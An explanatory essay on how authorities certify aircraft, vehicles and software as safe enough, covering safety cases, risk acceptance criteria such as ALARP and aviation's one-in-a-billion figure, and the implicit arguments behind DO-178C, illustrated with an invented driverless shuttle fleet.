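# How certification decides that a system is safe enough: the arguments about safety, risk and trust behind an approval

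## What a safety certificate says and how it is granted

Certification is a formal decision by an authority, or by a body it recognises, that a system or the process that made it meets stated requirements. Governments require it for products that can kill people if they fail, such as aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices. The maker usually applies for it, because the product cannot legally be sold or used without it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. In the European Union, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does, while each member state has its own approval authority for road vehicles. Passengers and passers-by rely on certification but seldom see the file behind it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) compares this to the way people rely on the licence of a surgeon or another driver.

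That paper also says that certification confirms that the maker took every step needed to avoid or minimise foreseeable risks. Most authorities promise less, and neither EASA nor the FAA declares an aircraft safe without qualification. EASA's public guide *Aircraft certification* describes the agency's certificate as testimony that a type of aircraft meets the EU's safety and environmental requirements. An FAA certificate likewise means that a design complies with the applicable standards.

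There is a larger judgement behind the statement about requirements. In *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?*, John Rushby (2006), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, defines certification as the judgement that a system is adequately safe for a given application in a given environment. The definition says "adequately" because nobody can achieve absolute safety. As Kelly (2003) explains in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, engineers can only show that a system is safe enough by some notion of tolerable risk. The application and environment matter because almost anything, even a house brick in Kelly's example, is dangerous in the wrong hands or the wrong place.

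*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), for example, takes the claim "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", about a device that gives patients controlled doses of insulin, and defines each part of it. The pump is the one in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers. "Adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard as low as reasonably practicable, not that no patient will come to harm. "Routine use" means use according to the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines. The claim no longer applies if a hospital rebuilds the pump with other parts or a nurse uses it for some other drug.

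### The words for risk and for argument

A *hazard* is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as a bus's brakes overheating on a long hill and losing force. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, so the risk from hot brakes depends on how often they would fail to stop the bus and how badly people would then be hurt. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines risk the same way and defines "safe" as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". Somebody therefore has to decide how much harm is unacceptable.

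A *norm* is a standard, regulation or guidance document against which people measure a product or process, such as a rule that a fully loaded bus must stop from a given speed within a given distance. Panels of experts usually write the standards, as *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes. *Conformity* means meeting a norm's requirements. A bus conforms to the braking rule if, fully loaded, it stops from the given speed within the given distance.

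The remaining terms concern reasoning, and several come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described how people argue for conclusions they cannot prove outright. A *claim* is what someone asserts, for instance that the bus can stop in time anywhere on its route. *Evidence* is the facts offered for the claim, here the record of the braking test. The *warrant* is the reason those facts are enough, here that the test was at least as severe as anything on the route and that the buses in service have the same brakes as the one tested. An *assumption* is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support, such as that the garage will replace worn brake pads. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For the bus, it would cover brakes, doors, fire and every other source of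 danger, and explain why the risk from each is low enough on this route.

Of all these the warrant is the easiest to leave out. A test record looks complete without it.

### From application to surveillance

Approvals differ between industries, but most go through the same stages. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026), a guide to aircraft certification, lists seven phases, while EASA counts four steps. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the law for road vehicles, has a comparable sequence.

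Certification begins with an application. An aircraft maker briefs the FAA on the design, its intended use and the factories, and the agency assigns a project manager and makes a first assessment of the risks. A car maker sends the approval authority an information folder of data, drawings and photographs. The maker may apply in only one member state for each type of vehicle, and must declare that no other authority has refused or withdrawn approval for that type. This rule prevents a maker refused in one country from trying the next.

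The two sides then settle which requirements apply, a set known in aviation as the certification basis. EASA starts from the rules in force on the date of the application. A conventional design may fit those rules as they stand, but for an unusual one the FAA can add special conditions, grant exemptions, or accept another measure that gives equivalent safety. The applicant also drafts certification plans, which state whether a test, an analysis, an inspection or a simulation will show that the design meets each requirement. The FAA examines these plans before the work starts. The parties therefore agree on what will count as enough evidence before most of it exists, and much of the safety reasoning happens in those discussions.

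Gathering the evidence takes longest. For large aircraft, EASA allows five years for the whole project, with extensions if necessary. The applicant analyses the structure, engines, control systems and flight performance, runs simulations, flies the aircraft, and tests on the ground whether the structure withstands fatigue and bird strikes. For European road vehicles, organisations called technical services do the testing on the authority's behalf. They must test vehicles representative of the type. Where a test procedure allows a range of values, they may pick any value in it, which makes it harder to tune a vehicle to one known test point. They may also demand access to the vehicle's software and algorithms.

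Authorities review the applicant's work while it is under way, but none repeats all of it. EASA's experts read documents in their offices in Cologne and watch some of the tests, looking more closely where the risk is higher. FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches its drawings before the agency authorises the official flight tests.

At the FAA, a final board meets, verifies that the applicant has satisfied every requirement, and issues the type certificate, which approves the design. A European vehicle authority must refuse approval if it finds that a vehicle type presents a serious risk to safety despite complying with all the applicable requirements, and it must send its reasons and evidence to the other member states and the European Commission. European legislators evidently expected vehicles that meet the requirements to be safe most of the time, but not always.

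The authority's work continues after approval. A type certificate covers a design, not each aircraft built to it, so the FAA also audits the factory and issues a separate production certificate. In Europe the car maker issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle, and the authority checks a statistically relevant number of vehicles and certificates against the approved type. The authority must also check or test production samples at least once every three years, unless the rules set another interval. The maker must record complaints, correct or recall vehicles that do not conform, and report any change to the particulars in the approval file. The authority can withdraw the approval if production drifts from the approved type.

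### Approval before sale, and certification by the maker

The United States has a different system for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency for road vehicle safety, issues no type approvals and certifies no vehicles, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). The maker certifies that its own vehicle complies with the federal safety standards, and the law requires it to take "reasonable care" in doing so. This is hardly certification under the definition at the start of this section, since no authority decides anything before the sale, but American law uses that word.

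After a maker certifies a vehicle, NHTSA runs its own compliance tests. If a vehicle fails to comply or has a safety defect, the maker must notify owners and provide a remedy. Civil penalties can reach $27,168 per violation. In a notice on the standards, NHTSA restated its position that their test procedures govern the agency's own testing. A maker may therefore certify a vehicle that NHTSA could not test by those procedures, as long as the maker has other good grounds to believe it complies.

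Under type approval, the maker must first persuade an outsider that its product is safe, while under self-certification it must satisfy itself and be ready to answer for the result. National temperament does not explain the difference, because the same federal government approves every airliner design before it enters service.

Self-certification also depends on the kind of standard. American law requires vehicle standards to be stated in objective terms, and a maker can fairly judge its own vehicle against a stopping distance. It is harder to see how a maker could fairly judge whether its vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", because someone has to decide what is unreasonable and the maker has an interest in the answer. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley Austin, describes a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving that uses this test, and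 contrasts it with the specific, objective American standards.

### Measuring the product and measuring the process

A braking test measures the product. The tester drives the bus, applies the brakes and records the stopping distance. An audit of how programmers wrote the braking software measures the process. The auditor, who may never see the bus, checks whether the programmers wrote down the requirements, reviewed one another's code, recorded the faults they found and tested each change.

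Nearly every approval uses both kinds of measurement. The FAA's flight tests assess the aircraft, and its audit of the factory's quality system assesses the organisation that builds it. The two kinds rely on very different warrants. A measured stopping distance is direct evidence that the brakes work, but a clean audit supports the claim that the software has no dangerous fault only if we also believe that people who work in this way rarely leave such faults behind. Kelly reports that engineers typically regard process arguments as weaker, but adds that they are widely used and can be worth having alongside direct evidence about the product. For software, there is often little choice but to use them, since nobody can test every situation that a large program will meet.

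Product tests have weak points too. A braking or emissions result is good evidence about the road only if the vehicle behaves there as it did in the test. European law turns this unstated assumption into a rule by forbidding car makers to build in any strategy that makes a vehicle comply during a test but not in normal driving.

### The argument behind every approval

An approval of a bus's brakes might rest on a single sheet of paper that gives a stopping distance. Someone still had to reason from that number to the belief that passengers and pedestrians will be safe. Rushby argues in *Runtime Certification* that all assurance rests on arguments meant to justify claims from evidence, but that standards usually define only the evidence and leave the claims and arguments implicit. An *implicit argument* is reasoning from evidence to safety that an approval relies on but nobody has written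 down.

Kelly calls prescriptive requirements a third party's expression of a safety argument. The committee that fixed the stopping distance presumably had reasons based on traffic speeds and how quickly people step off kerbs. A maker who meets the rule relies on those reasons, often without knowing them. Applicants who write a safety case can also leave the reasoning unstated. Many of the safety cases Kelly reviewed contained hundreds of pages of fault analysis but very little on how it related to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess at what Kelly calls an "unwritten and implicit argument".

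This can be acceptable. The rule for a town bus rests on long experience with other buses, and spelling out the whole argument might cost a great deal and change nothing. The case for writing it down is stronger when that experience is missing, as Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer software engineering institute IESE argue in an article for KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work. They recommend assurance cases for technologies with too short a record in dangerous settings, including autonomous systems. An assurance case has the same form as a safety case but can argue for any property, not only safety. In their example, a product is safe if its electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable, which in turn requires adequate insulation. The argument holds only under stated assumptions, for instance that the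 user has some experience. Writing it out lets others challenge each step. In *Just-In-Time Certification*, Rushby similarly argues that even those who follow standards should at least expose and examine the claims, arguments and assumptions that the standards contain.

### An invented fleet of shuttles

The following invented example recurs throughout. A town wants to run 50 driverless shuttles on a fixed route. Each carries up to twelve passengers at no more than 30 km/h and runs 3,000 hours a year, so the fleet runs 150,000 hours a year. Part of the shuttles' software learned to recognise pedestrians from recorded street scenes. The shuttles' *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, covers the streets on the route, by day or under street lighting, in any weather except snow and thick fog.

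With those figures, the shuttle would count as a motor vehicle under European Union law, which covers vehicles with at least four wheels and a design speed above 25 km/h, so it would need approval before sale. In the United States it would count as a bus because it carries more than ten people, and its maker would certify it against the standards for buses. According to Sidley, as of March 2026 there was no federal regulation specific to automated driving for the maker to certify against.

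Suppose that an authority has to approve the fleet. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, divides the assurance of any system into four claims: the requirements match what the customer intends, the assumptions describe the world correctly, the specification satisfies the requirements, and the finished system satisfies the specification. Applied to the shuttles, and with the factory, the operator and the passage of time added, they come to a long list. The authority would have to believe that:

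1. The list of hazards has no serious gap. Hitting a pedestrian and closing a door on a passenger are obvious entries. Braking so hard that a standing passenger falls is less so, and so is stopping across the exit of the fire station.
2. The requirements, if the shuttle meets them, deal with those hazards and still leave the town with a usable bus service.
3. The assumptions about the route are true, including how fast other traffic really goes and how many children cross outside the school.
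4. The specification satisfies the requirements, and the shuttle as built satisfies the specification. This includes the pedestrian detector, although no programmer ever wrote down what a pedestrian looks like.
5. The test results hold for the town. The shuttles in service run the same software as the ones on the test track, and the dummies on the track were enough like people on a wet evening in November.
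6. All 50 shuttles match the one that the engineers tested.
7. The *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place, is acceptable over 150,000 hours a year.
8. The operator will clean the sensors, take the shuttles off the road when it snows, and report near misses as well as collisions.
9. The people who did the analyses and the tests were competent, and were free to report bad results.
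10. All of this will still be true after the next software update, and after the town builds a roundabout on the route.

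## How much risk counts as acceptable

The seventh item on the shuttle list, that the residual risk is acceptable over 150,000 hours a year, differs from the rest because no test alone can settle it. Engineers also need an *acceptance criterion*, a rule that sets the allowable risk, against which to compare their failure analyses and test results.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, name three sources for a rule on how much risk is acceptable: the performance of an existing system, a standard, and the views of people who know the setting. Their method for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe takes the acceptable risk as an input rather than deriving it. Regulators and engineers devised the criteria below for workplaces, railways, nuclear power stations and Concorde, and each still relies on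 assumptions from its original setting.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call a risk that meets this test ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes in its guidance. An employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may stop only when the sacrifice outweighs the risk by "a gross disproportion".

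UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft by British pipeline operators that summarises HSE's view, turns the test into a formula. An operator may leave out a safety measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The benefit is the money value of the harm that the measure would prevent. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values a permanently incapacitating illness at £193,100, for example, and a minor one at £530. The factor weights the comparison towards safety, and it rises with the risk. HSE has no formula for the factor. Its nuclear inspectors took as their starting point the figures in HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, which examined plans for a nuclear power station in Suffolk in the 1980s. Those figures were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

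Suppose that extra side sensors on the invented shuttles would prevent 0.05 expected deaths over ten years. In 2016 British authorities valued preventing one death at £1.83 million, so the benefit, counting deaths only, is about £92,000. With a factor of 2 the maker would have to spend up to £3,700 per shuttle, and with a factor of 10 up to £18,300. Sensors costing £10,000 per shuttle would therefore be required with a factor of 10 but not with a factor of 2, and nobody measured either factor. The £1.83 million is no better supported, since it came from an opinion survey of 167 people some twenty years earlier, and critics have argued for a figure about ten times as high.

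Inspectors seldom rely on this arithmetic. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats the test as mainly qualitative. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* bases it on what more the operator could do and why the operator should not do it. Whether the operator can afford the measure does not matter. Often nobody has to weigh anything, because inspectors accept "relevant good practice", meaning controls that usually bring the risk low enough in similar circumstances. ONR warns that this helps less with novel systems, where existing practice is only a starting point. For example, there is no long-settled practice for how many sensors a driverless shuttle needs.

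ALARP by itself also sets no upper limit on risk. If the best detector anyone could reasonably build missed one stop sign in 200, its maker would have done everything practicable, but the vehicle would still be dangerous.

### The limits around ALARP

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions, HSE treats a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, operators must cut such a risk "almost irrespective of cost". Below a lower limit, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and HSE would not usually ask operators to reduce it further. Between the limits, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of its benefits, provided that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

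The upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". The lower limit is 1 in a million for both.

These figures began as a response to Sir Frank Layfield's report on the Sizewell B inquiry, which found that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk and that public opinion should underlie them, as HSE recounts in its document on nuclear power stations. HSE proposed the limit for workers in that document. It derived the upper limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and they reflect international agreements. The lower limit is based on a comparison with a person's risk of death from all causes, which, averaged over a lifetime, is about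 1 in 100 a year, ten thousand times higher than the limit.

HSE also has a limit for accidents that kill many people at once. For a single major industrial site, the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit, which became a standard for other sites, goes back to a political decision about the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports on their risks, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable.

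HSE concedes that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, so building sites could have been twenty times as deadly without reaching the limit. In practice, the main constraint is the duty to keep reducing risk. HSE calls its figures guidelines to interpret with common sense, but many firms use them as targets. The consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise this practice in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

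### No worse than before, or small beside other causes of death

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". The maker takes the safety record of a comparable existing system, and the new one must do at least as well overall. A new train may therefore be worse on one hazard, such as door accidents, if it makes up for that elsewhere.

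Under GAMAB, nobody has to say what a life is worth. But using it means assuming that people accept the risk of the existing system, when they may simply have had no say in it. It also requires a system to compare with. For the shuttles, the obvious choice is a town bus with a driver, but one town's buses may go for decades without killing anyone. The maker would therefore have to use national figures, which also cover night services, faster roads and buses of every age.

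Minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, starts from the death rate that people face anyway and uses the rate for the age group in which it is lowest, children between about 5 and 15. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. It then assumes, without a count to support the figure, that each person is exposed to about twenty technical systems at once, and it allows each system a twentieth of the rate, which is 1 in 100,000 per person per year. The rule doesn't take account of benefits, costs or the number of people exposed, so a system that exposed ten million people to the maximum risk would pass even though it would kill about a hundred of them a year.

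### Aviation's one in a billion

In civil aviation, the worse the effects of a failure, the rarer it must be. The FAA's current guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts "failure conditions" into classes by the severity of their effects. A failure condition is a state that one or more failures can put an aircraft in. The guidance sets a maximum acceptable average probability per flight hour for each class.

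| Class | Effects | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

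The last figure, one in a billion, goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that 10 percent of them came from hazards in the aircraft's systems, and concluded that such hazards should together cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

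10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The FAA has harmonised its classes and probabilities with EASA's. In the European derivation, as the training firm Sassofia (2024) restates it, the hundred conditions are explicitly an arbitrary assumption.

A hypothetical airliner fleet shows how much depends on that number. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in total. One catastrophic condition at the limit would cause 0.09 expected accidents, which fits the FAA's description of such a condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the life of the whole fleet. A hundred conditions at the limit would cause nine expected accidents. The criterion therefore protects passengers only if most of the conditions are much rarer than it requires.

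The FAA has kept the values because aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service, not because of how the figure was derived. Those aircraft also had to meet a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the FAA warns that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. It adds that the values are not goals for the accident rate and apply only to hazards that can be analysed statistically. Complex software does not wear out or break at a steady rate, so the FAA relies on disciplined development to deal with software errors. If another industry copied the number without the single-failure rule and the decades of service, it would lack most of the support for using it.

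### Comparison with a human driver

A driverless vehicle can also be judged against the human driver it replaces. Engineers speak of a *positive risk balance* when automated vehicles cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers do. The reasoning resembles GAMAB, except that the existing system includes a human.

European law builds on this comparison. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria but must take into account, where available, accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art in technology.

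Comparing an automated vehicle with the average driver, a careful driver or the state of the art can give quite different thresholds. Accident data include drunk and exhausted drivers, so an automated vehicle could beat the average and still drive worse than a careful person. Careful drivers set a stricter standard, but accident statistics do not list them separately. The state of the art changes over time and may be stricter still.

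A footnote to the same point gives a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU, which "could be considered" when such vehicles enter the market. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result involves no unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the clause, its footnote or the definition of unreasonable risk.

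At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the invented fleet's 150,000 hours a year would lead to 0.015 expected deaths a year, or one in about 67 years. The chance of at least one death in ten years is about 14 percent. If a thousand towns ran the same fleet at the same rate, the shuttles would kill about 15 people a year. Whether a maker could demonstrate so low a rate is a separate problem.

Measuring risk per hour is also a choice, and it favours slow vehicles. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a shuttle that averages 15 km/h causes about 7 deaths per billion kilometres, while a coach that averages 75 km/h causes just over one. A maker that may choose its own measure therefore has some room to choose one that makes its vehicle look safer. The authority must still be satisfied with the evidence, and once it is, the regulation deems the residual risk acceptable for entry into service.

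### Who bears the risk

Suppose the town has 15,000 inhabitants. Spread evenly, 0.015 deaths a year is an annual risk of 1 in a million for each of them. That is a tenth of the MEM limit and equal to HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk.

Now suppose half of the risk falls on 300 children who cross the route outside the school. Each child's risk is then 1 in 40,000 a year, which is two and a half times the MEM limit and 25 times HSE's lower boundary, but still well below the upper limit for the public. The fleet still meets the 10⁻⁷ in the footnote, because the total risk has not changed.

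HSE recognises that a hazard with a low average risk can still "impact unfairly on vulnerable groups", and gives domestic gas as an example. In the late 1990s gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, which is below the lower limit. But some landlords skipped the safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires operators to work out individual risk for hypothetical people at greatest risk, and to weigh any risk that a measure transfers to other people against the measure's benefits.

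Braking can shift risk from people outside a vehicle to people inside it. A hard stop may save a pedestrian but throw a standing passenger to the floor. For vehicles with standing passengers, the European Commission's test scenarios assume a maximum braking rate of 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, but 6 m/s² when a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger. The regulation also forbids designers to rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside, or to weight lives by personal characteristics. These rules are about fairness, and nobody could derive them from an average death rate.

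Benefits are unevenly spread too. The operator saves drivers' wages and passengers get a bus service, while a cyclist who never boards a shuttle gets only the risk. Adding up everyone's gains and losses can justify the fleet without showing this. HSE at least treats an imposed risk differently from one that comes with a job, by setting a limit for the public ten times stricter than the one for workers.

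People can therefore agree completely about the figures and still disagree about what is "unreasonable". In 1993 four young people died in a canoeing accident in Lyme Bay. When the authorities proposed to license providers of such activities, they acknowledged that the historic risk of death was low and that licensing was normally for much more dangerous work. Respondents to the public consultation still supported licensing. HSE interpreted this as an expectation that organisations taking young people into challenging situations should meet a very high standard of care, rather than a misjudgement of the odds. Even the European definition of unreasonable risk, which looks more like a measurement, requires someone to choose which drivers and services to compare and to decide whether only the total matters.

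### Fixed numbers or judgement

With a fixed number, every applicant knows in advance how much risk the authority will accept, and the limit is the same for a favoured company as for a newcomer. Engineers can divide the permitted risk among the brakes, the steering and the sensors. Outsiders can see when somebody relaxes the limit, which was much of Layfield's point about publication. Without a number, a maker that has already spent its budget will be tempted to conclude that whatever risk remains is acceptable.

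People also tend to trust estimates too much when they are expressed as numbers. HSE warns that a calculated risk depends on which past accidents the analyst includes and over what period, and that using such estimates alone can lead to inadequate safety. A numerical target can also lead makers to stop reducing risk too early. A maker whose shuttles cause 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour meets the indicative figure and has no reason to add a cheap sensor that would halve the rate, though ALARP would require it to.

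Judgement works better for new technology and for public concerns that do not appear in death rates, and it can become stricter as engineers find better methods. It is also harder to predict and to check. Two inspectors may disagree about what is grossly disproportionate, and an applicant with a worse product may do better because it has good lawyers. Unless the authority demands written reasons, relying on judgement leaves more of the argument implicit, and outsiders cannot examine that part.

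HSE sees problems with relying on any single approach. Strict limits on each individual's risk can lead regulators to assume unrealistic worst cases, cost-benefit tests set no upper bound on risk, and a rule that always demanded the best technology would require furniture makers to install the equipment that keeps medicine factories clinically clean. HSE's own framework combines all three approaches. The FAA likewise uses engineering judgement and the single-failure rule alongside its probabilities.

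For the shuttles, an average rate alone looks worse than a similar combination of a published limit on the risk to the most exposed person and a duty to reduce that risk further wherever reasonably practicable. To apply the limit, the maker would have to calculate the risk to the children outside the school, which the average hides. Point 7.1.1 allows a maker to adopt such a criterion but does not require it. HSE describes its own limits as the outcome of deliberation and negotiation that reflect the values of those affected, but the people who cross the road in front of a shuttle have no say in the maker's design decisions.

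## How compliance with a standard stands in for safety

The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is about one in a billion flight hours, but nobody has to show that flight software meets it. No one could test the software for long enough. Software fails because somebody specified or designed it wrongly, not because it wears out like a pump or relay, so engineers have no failure rate to look up.

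Makers of aircraft, cars and industrial machinery therefore use a substitute. They work out how bad the effects of a failure could be, assign a level based on that severity, and look up what the developers must do at that level. If the developers have met those requirements, the authority accepts the software as safe enough.

### From severity to a list of objectives

The main document of this kind for airliners is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. A joint committee of RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE finished it in 2011, and the authorities recognised it in 2013. Its predecessor, DO-178B, had been the usual route to approval for airline software for about two decades.

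Before anyone applies DO-178C, engineers carry out a separate safety assessment of the aircraft's systems. They set the software's level according to the worst effect its failure would have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every decision, with each condition in it shown to affect the outcome |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
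| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount |
| E | None | No objectives of any kind |

Like test coverage, the number of objectives changes with the level. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* gives 63 for Level C, 69 for Level B and 71 for Level A. An objective states a result, for instance that the software's requirements comply with those of the whole system. The developers may propose their own activities for reaching it, if the authority agrees. At the higher levels, someone independent of the developers must also confirm some of the results.

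To see how the coverage rules differ, suppose that the invented shuttle's software opens the doors if the shuttle is standing still and either it is at a stop or a passenger has pulled the emergency handle. A single test in which the doors open may run every statement, which is enough for Level C. Level B also needs a test in which the doors stay shut. Level A needs tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which engineers call *modified condition/decision coverage*. That takes four tests, while trying every combination would take eight. With ten conditions, it would take at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

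Suppose the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", so that the handle works only at a stop. One test with all three conditions true and one with all three false would satisfy Level B but miss the mistake, which the four tests for Level A would find.

Many standards outside aviation are modeled on IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with a range of failure rates. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4. A function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail between one time in 100 and one in 10 at SIL 1, and between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

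Suppose the shuttle's engineers assign SIL 3 to the system that keeps the vehicle from moving while a door is open. SIL 3 allows at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or 0.015 a year across the fleet. For the relays and sensors, the engineers can add up failure rates from industry databases and compare the total with the limit. For the software, they look up SIL 3 in tables of recommended techniques and choose an accepted combination. Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that the target probabilities apply only to random hardware faults, and that the standards do not define how effective the software techniques must be. The finished system's single SIL 3 label means a calculated failure rate for the hardware and a set of working methods for the software.

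DO-178B at least warned that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate, and that the safety assessment cannot use the level as if it did.

### The missing reason

The reasoning behind an approval at Level A goes like this:

1. A failure of this software could destroy the aircraft.
2. Software with such effects belongs at Level A.
3. Level A has 71 objectives.
4. The developers have met all of them.
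5. The software is therefore safe enough to fly.

An assessor can check the first four statements against documents. The fifth follows from them only with a warrant, a reason why these 71 objectives are enough for software that everyone aboard depends on. Neither DO-178C nor IEC 61508 states such a warrant explicitly.

Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, call this a missing argument and explain why it is hard to supply. A required failure rate describes how often the software may go wrong in use, whereas a record of careful development describes how much reason people have to be confident in it. The standards treat a certain amount of confidence as good enough for a certain failure rate without justifying it. Habli and colleagues quote the safety engineer Redmill, who wrote in 2000 that the processes assigned to each SIL came from "value judgements" and that even careful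 adherence to them would not necessarily achieve the level. They also quote McDermid, another safety engineer, who looked for evidence that the processes for higher levels produce software that fails less often. The evidence did not support that assumption, though McDermid did not regard the assessment as conclusive.

The coverage rules are among the few for which the committee published its reasons. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway examined DO-248C, a companion volume with a section on the rationale for DO-178C. According to that section, the committee "deemed satisfactory" a set of tests that runs every statement for Level C, and considered decision coverage sufficient for the more serious hazard at Level B. Level A is the only level for which the section describes how the committee reached its decision. The committee wanted to explore all of the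 logic in such software, found this impractical, and compromised on a method that three aircraft programmes had borrowed from hardware testing. This explains why the committee did not require more, but not why the method it chose is sufficient.

### Writing out the argument of DO-178C

Between 2012 and 2018, two NASA researchers tried to recover the whole argument in an FAA-sponsored project. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) presents the result as diagrams that lead from evidence to a conclusion about the software. The researchers kept as close as they could to the committee's own words, speculated as little as possible, and finished describing the argument before judging it.

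They began with Level D, the least demanding level that has objectives. The conclusion there is that the software does its job and is safe enough for Level D. Two premises support it:

- The high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, are a satisfactory refinement of the requirements that the system's designers gave to the software.
- The executable code, the version that actually runs on the aircraft's computer, is a satisfactory refinement of those high-level requirements.

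Both premises are about *correctness* (whether the software meets its requirements), not safety. Holloway and Graydon stress that correctness does not generally imply safety. DO-178C can treat the two as equivalent only because it assumes that a separate safety assessment has already put everything needed for safety into the requirements. If developers add requirements, they must pass them back to the people doing that assessment.

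Suppose the shuttle's designers require that it never move with a door open. The software team turns this into a requirement to cut power to the motor when the front door's sensor reads "open", but forgets the rear door. Code that meets the team's requirement will still let the shuttle drive off with the rear door open, so the second premise isn't enough without the first. Now suppose the team remembers both doors, but nobody doing the safety assessment thought of a coat strap caught in a closed door. Both premises are then true, but the shuttle can still drag a passenger along the road.

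Each premise has its own supporting argument. For the first, developers must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can each be traced to their source. For the second, they must show that the code complies with the high-level requirements, handles abnormal inputs and works on the computer it will run on. They must also show that the barriers between separate pieces of software hold, and that any settings files are correct and complete.

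Most of the remaining Level D objectives are about how people worked. Holloway and Graydon put these in a separate *confidence argument*, which is meant to show that the evidence for correctness is reliable. It covers planning, checks on the verification itself, control of versions and changes, quality assurance, and dealings with the certification authority. Version control, for example, does not make code correct, but without it the test results on file might belong to last month's version.

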